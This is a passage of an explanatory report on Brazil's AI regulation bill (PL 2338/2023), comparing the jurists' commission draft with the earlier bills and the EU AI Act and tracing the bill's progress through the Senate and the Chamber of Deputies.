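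The committee approved its text unanimously on 5 December 2024, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil. The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* lists four senators who voted against it and shows that the Senate shelved the three earlier bills.

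### Where is the bill now?

The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where Aguinaldo Ribeiro became rapporteur. In August 2025 Direitos na Rede (2025), a coalition of digital-rights groups, proposed changes to the article on preliminary assessment and to the risk lists. It wanted to stop large corporate groups from avoiding the law's duties by leaving high-risk development to firms they would later absorb.

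On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro's report was still unfinished, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that Motta also wanted to talk to the Senate first. An agreement would help because the bill began in the Senate, which would have the final say on any Chamber amendments. Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, during the election campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026), and the Chamber was still discussing the bill in October.

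## How did the report justify its choices against the earlier bills and foreign models?

The commission started its defence of the draft from the claim that protecting rights and creating economic value can coexist. According to the memorandum in Senado Federal's report, the draft has two aims. One is to protect "the most vulnerable link", the person whom AI already affects every day, including through the advertisements she sees and her applications for credit. The other is to make the rules predictable enough for companies to innovate. The commission said that Brazil's consumer code and labour law face the same kind of challenge.

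This argument is strongest on legal certainty. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Cueva told the June seminar that people feared early regulation would inhibit innovation, but that others thought the lack of a law was discouraging investment. A bank that knows which tests its credit-scoring system must pass, for example, can at least plan for them.

The argument is weaker when rights limit the use of data. Christian Troncoso told the seminar that there were "certainly" trade-offs between AI innovation and data protection. Bojana Bellamy, president of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, said that a company may need data about race to find out whether a system discriminates by race, but privacy rules encourage it to hold less of that data. The draft requires both bias prevention and data protection, but the commission did not discuss the conflict between them in the memorandum.

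The report's other main argument was that Brazil needs its own rules because of its inequalities, particularly racism. Mendes had made this point when she opened the seminar, saying the hearings had shown how inequality, discrimination and structural racism could worsen AI's risks.

### What was wrong with the earlier bills?

The memorandum names the three earlier bills but does not rebut them. Speakers at the hearings and the seminar criticized them, focusing mostly on Bill 21/2020. Of the two Senate bills, Bill 872/2021 set out ethical guidelines, while Bill 5.051/2019 treated AI as an aid to human decisions and made the human supervisor liable for damage.

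The table compares Bill 21/2020, as Cueva and the speakers described it, with the commission's draft.

| Subject | Bill 21/2020 | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | No method of supervision | An authority that can investigate and order impact assessments |
| Sanctions | None | Fines and suspension |
| Classifying risk | Intervention in proportion to risk, but nobody named to classify it | The supplier classifies, and the authority can reclassify |
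| Prohibited uses | None | Three |
| Public security | No limits | Continuous remote biometric identification needs a federal law and a court order |
| Explaining results | Transparency, but no principle of explainability | A right to an explanation |
| Liability | Fault-based | Strict for high-risk and banned systems, presumed fault for others |

Cueva considered liability perhaps the most criticised part of the bill. He said fault-based liability went against world trends and the bill ignored consumer law. But Mendes said on 1 December that the bill, like the draft, had preserved the consumer code's liability rules, according to the Senado Federal's record. If she was right, the bill and the draft differ mainly for people harmed outside a consumer relationship, who would have had to prove fault under the bill.

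Public security is a clearer difference. Paulo Rená objected that the bill put no limit on police use of AI and mentioned a social movement to ban facial recognition in policing because the technology had proved inescapably racist. The commission partly addressed this criticism by setting conditions on biometric identification. But it had described racism as central to Brazil, so it needed to explain why it stopped short of a ban, and it did not do so in the memorandum.

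The bill also had defenders. Caroline Tauk praised its rule that state intervention should be proportionate to risk, and Carlos Affonso, who wanted more concrete duties, liked its support for regulatory sandboxes. The commission's draft includes both ideas. Mendes called the Chamber's initiative "pioneering" and credited it with including internationally recognised principles. She said the commission had sought to go further, and its draft did turn many of those principles into duties.

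### Why not a law of principles?

According to Senado Federal's summary, most speakers at the hearings wanted concrete provisions. The footnotes quote twelve of about 60 speakers in support of that view and four in support of a more general law, but many speakers did not address the question or take a clear side.

Luca Belli said Brazil could have either a useless law or one that people could translate into specific, intelligible obligations. Jamila Venturini and Alexandre Pacheco da Silva also thought principles were not enough.

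On the other side, Ana Paula Bialer opposed detailing rights in the law and preferred incentives for companies to regulate themselves, with state commands if that failed. Caitlin Mulholland thought the debate had not matured enough for the law to go beyond principles. Diogo Cortiz argued on technical grounds that a rule which works well for computer vision might be impossible to apply to software that processes language.

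The commission sided with the majority but took some account of the problem Cortiz raised. Its high-risk list classifies systems by purpose rather than by technique, so a recruitment system falls into the same category whether it analyses videos or written applications. But the duty to make high-risk results explainable could be much harder to meet with some techniques than with others. Even Belli, who wanted specific duties, warned that the developer of an algorithm with 50,000 variables might be unable to explain its results.

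Speakers at the hearings also raised the idea of combining rights and risk. Ivar Hartmann said lawmakers did not have to choose between the two and should ask how much of each to include. José Renato Laranjeira proposed a structure close to the draft's, in which the law would apply to every system but with more care for those that could have a greater impact.

Andriei Gutierrez doubted that data protection was the right model, because privacy is a fundamental right and AI is a technology. But the draft gives rights to the people affected by AI, who need them even if a company manages risk well. Eike Gräf of the European Commission told the seminar that a system could comply with the EU's proposed AI law and still violate fundamental rights, depending on how someone used it. A credit-scoring system could pass every test before its release and still wrongly refuse an applicant. A right to contest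 the result would help that applicant, even if risk rules make such errors less common.

### Why create a central authority?

The commission appeared to go against the main view at the hearings, where most speakers who discussed the question favoured sectoral regulation. Under that approach, the central bank would supervise AI in banking, for example, and the health regulator would supervise it in medicine. Loren Spíndola said Brazil was already closer to the decentralised model of the United States. David Vladeck later told the seminar that under the US model, the road-traffic regulator deals with autonomous vehicles, and specialists in each field supervise the AI used there.

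There were also practical arguments for this. Fernando Filgueiras doubted that a single body could regulate every use of AI and preferred to build on the state's existing capacities. Virgílio Almeida said a new agency would struggle to recruit qualified staff because companies were competing for the same people. Crisleine Yamaji worried that banks would face two supervisors for the same conduct.

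Several supporters of sectoral rules also wanted regulators to coordinate. Belli warned that regulators could otherwise impose conflicting requirements, and Laranjeira wanted a central body to coordinate them. Hartmann went further and called for an independent AI agency.

Mendes argued that a central authority was needed to examine impact assessments, update the high-risk list and monitor whether companies met their duties. These reasons follow from the commission's earlier choices. Raquel Lima Saraiva had argued that a supervisory authority made no sense under a law that only set out principles, but the commission's draft imposes duties that need supervision. It also has one high-risk list for the whole economy, which separate agencies could not easily keep consistent. Recruitment software, for example, is sold to banks, hospitals and shops, so no sector regulator would be the obvious one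 to supervise it.

As a compromise, the authority would coordinate with sector regulators rather than replace them. This addresses Belli's concern better than Yamaji's, because a bank could still have to satisfy both the central bank and the AI authority.

The draft also does little to ensure independent oversight. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, wanted an independent agency to act on violations, and Marc Rotenberg and Maria Paz Canales asked for independent oversight. The draft lets the executive designate the authority, and Mendes mentioned no guarantee of independence when she summarised the draft. The constitution may partly explain this, because it lets only the president propose laws that create federal bodies.

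### How much did the draft take from Europe?

In the memorandum, the commission wrote that its proposal "is not and should not be" a legal transplant (*transplante legal*), a foreign rule copied into Brazilian law. RedeGN later objected that the jurists' text was strongly inspired by a model that critics had already attacked, presumably the European one. The best way to test the jurists' claim is therefore to compare their text with the European Commission's proposal of April 2021.

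| Use of AI | EU proposal, 2021 | Commission's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful subliminal techniques | Banned | Banned |
| Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities to cause harm | Banned for vulnerabilities due to age or disability | Banned, with age and disability as examples |
| Social scoring by public authorities | Banned if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or harms people in unrelated contexts | Banned if illegitimate or disproportionate |
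| Remote biometric identification by police in public | Live use banned, with three exceptions | Continuous use allowed only under a specific federal law, in three cases |
| Infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, credit, emergency response, justice, biometrics, policing and migration | High risk | High risk |
| Health care and autonomous vehicles | Mainly covered through product-safety laws | High risk by name |

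The draft resembles the EU proposal too closely for it to be a coincidence. All three of its prohibitions have a counterpart in the EU proposal, and so do most of its high-risk purposes. The rules on biometric identification also have a similar structure, with exceptions for serious crimes and for finding victims. The Brazilian exception for serious crimes is looser, covering those with a maximum sentence of more than two years, whereas the EU proposal required at least three years and limited the exception to a set list of offences.

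Some differences are useful adaptations. Because the draft gives age and disability only as examples, its ban could also protect people who are vulnerable for other reasons, such as poverty. Mendes said the bans on manipulation might not be a great innovation, because Brazil's consumer code already prohibited similar practices. Naming health care and vehicles also makes sense because Brazil cannot rely on the EU's product-safety laws.

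The largest difference from the EU's 2021 proposal is the chapter on rights. The EU proposal put most of its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and did not give affected people a right to an explanation or a human review. European speakers had criticised this approach at the seminar. Hans Wolfgang Micklitz said that the big AI proposals lacked the consumer's perspective, and Carly Kind, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought that treating AI as a product or service caused difficulties. The commission's draft gave people six rights and kept the consumer code in force. The EU later added a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions to its final law in 2024.

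These rights are also partly foreign in origin, since they build on the LGPD, which drew on the EU's data protection regulation. Belli told the hearings about a Chinese rule that requires an explanation of any recommendation that could influence people, whatever the level of risk. The draft's right to an explanation is similarly broad, although the commission did not cite China as a source.

The draft adopts the European idea of linking strict liability to high-risk systems, but requires full reparation for victims. Mafalda Miranda Barbosa told the seminar that a European proposal made this link but could cap compensation, and she warned that a cap might be too low when one system harms many people.

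Bill 21/2020 also drew on foreign sources. Cueva said that its attention to risk and context came from Europe and its decentralised supervision from the United States. The senators were therefore choosing between two combinations of foreign ideas, and the commission's included Europe's prohibitions and high-risk list. The denial that the commission's draft was a transplant understates how much it borrowed for those two lists. The denial is more convincing for the draft as a whole, because of its definitions of discrimination, which came from the Inter-American convention, and its rights and liability rules.

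### Who warned against a legal transplant?

The commission attributed the warning to "several experts" at the June seminar, but the memorandum does not name them. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a legal scholar at York University in Canada, gave a similar warning. He asked the commission to consider Brazil's history in order to prevent "algorithmic colonialism", and he advised caution about foreign AI systems because they could bring in biases. Nanjira Sambuli of the Carnegie Endowment said that preventing discrimination was doubly difficult for Kenya and Brazil because the technology came from foreign companies.

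Both were talking mainly about imported technology. Their comments support the commission indirectly, because a system that works fairly in one country may discriminate in another, and Brazil might then need different safeguards. But they are not advice against adopting foreign law. Hoffmann-Riem did discuss the law itself. He said Brazil should take care to cover emerging problems even if European work guided it, but he did not tell Brazil to avoid the European model.

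Other guests at the seminar encouraged Brazil to stay close to foreign rules. Troncoso recommended the OECD's principles, Rotenberg praised the recommendations in the European proposal, and Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted more harmonised regulation. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum said it was no longer possible to think of AI as a national ecosystem. The commission therefore heard reasons both to adapt foreign rules and to align with them, but the memorandum mentions only the warnings.

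The commission was more open about foreign influence elsewhere in the memorandum. It gave impact assessments their own section of the draft because they were prominent in American and European regulation. Alessandro Mantelero, of the Polytechnic University of Turin, had advised against putting an assessment model in the law, since guidelines could be adapted more easily to each case. The commission wrote the basic stages into the draft and left some of the details to later regulation.

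### What can the study of OECD countries support?

The Senate's legislative advisers described which bodies regulated AI in 31 countries, what powers they had and how they worked. The arrangements varied widely, and the advisers recommended none of them as the model for Brazil. Their study therefore shows that a central authority was one option among several, but it does not show that one would work better than sectoral regulation. Most developed countries did not yet have an AI law, as João Paulo Cândia Veiga had pointed out at the hearings, so there was little experience of enforcement to compare.

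The study also leaves out seven of the 38 countries that were OECD members in 2022, including Portugal, whose legal tradition is close to Brazil's, and Spain, which was already planning a dedicated AI agency. China and India are absent because they are not members. The study gives Germany about seven pages, but Costa Rica and Hungary less than one each.

The commission did not cite the study in the memorandum. Mendes defended the central authority by referring to the hearings and written contributions. The study is best read as background to that decision.

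### Was it too early, or too expensive?

Several speakers thought Brazil should wait. Sergio Paulo Gallindo said advanced countries legislated late to encourage innovation, and he wanted lawmakers to let the technology mature before intervening. Ricardo Campos said Brazil did not need to be the first country to regulate AI. Almeida worried about path dependence, in which an early law makes it harder to respond to later technologies.

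Mendes said in the 1 December presentation that AI was already part of many public and private activities, which is an answer to Gallindo. People who had lost a loan or a job because of a faulty system would gain little from a law passed only after the technology had matured. The authority's power to update the high-risk list only partly solves Almeida's problem, because only Congress could change the basic duties.

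Campos's concern has mattered less than he expected, because the EU adopted its law first.

The objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Gustavo Camargo warned that too many obligations could damage Brazilian industry and technological development, and Bellamy told the seminar that heavy responsibilities could make companies hesitate to use AI. The commission limited costs by reserving most of the expensive duties for high-risk systems, but the memorandum has no estimate of those costs. A small company with a high-risk product would need much of the same documentation and testing as a large one. Mantelero gave a reason to include small companies, which is that many minor harms can add up to a major one, but this does not reduce their compliance costs.

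Besides sandboxes, the commission offered companies and researchers some direct help through a copyright exception in Article 42 for data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of text or other material. Research institutions, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries could mine protected works without infringing copyright, provided the purpose was not expressive. The commission wrote that this would remove legal uncertainty and put Brazilian and foreign organisations on an equal footing. Other organisations would qualify only in specific situations, so the exception would probably help a university more than a start-up training a commercial model.
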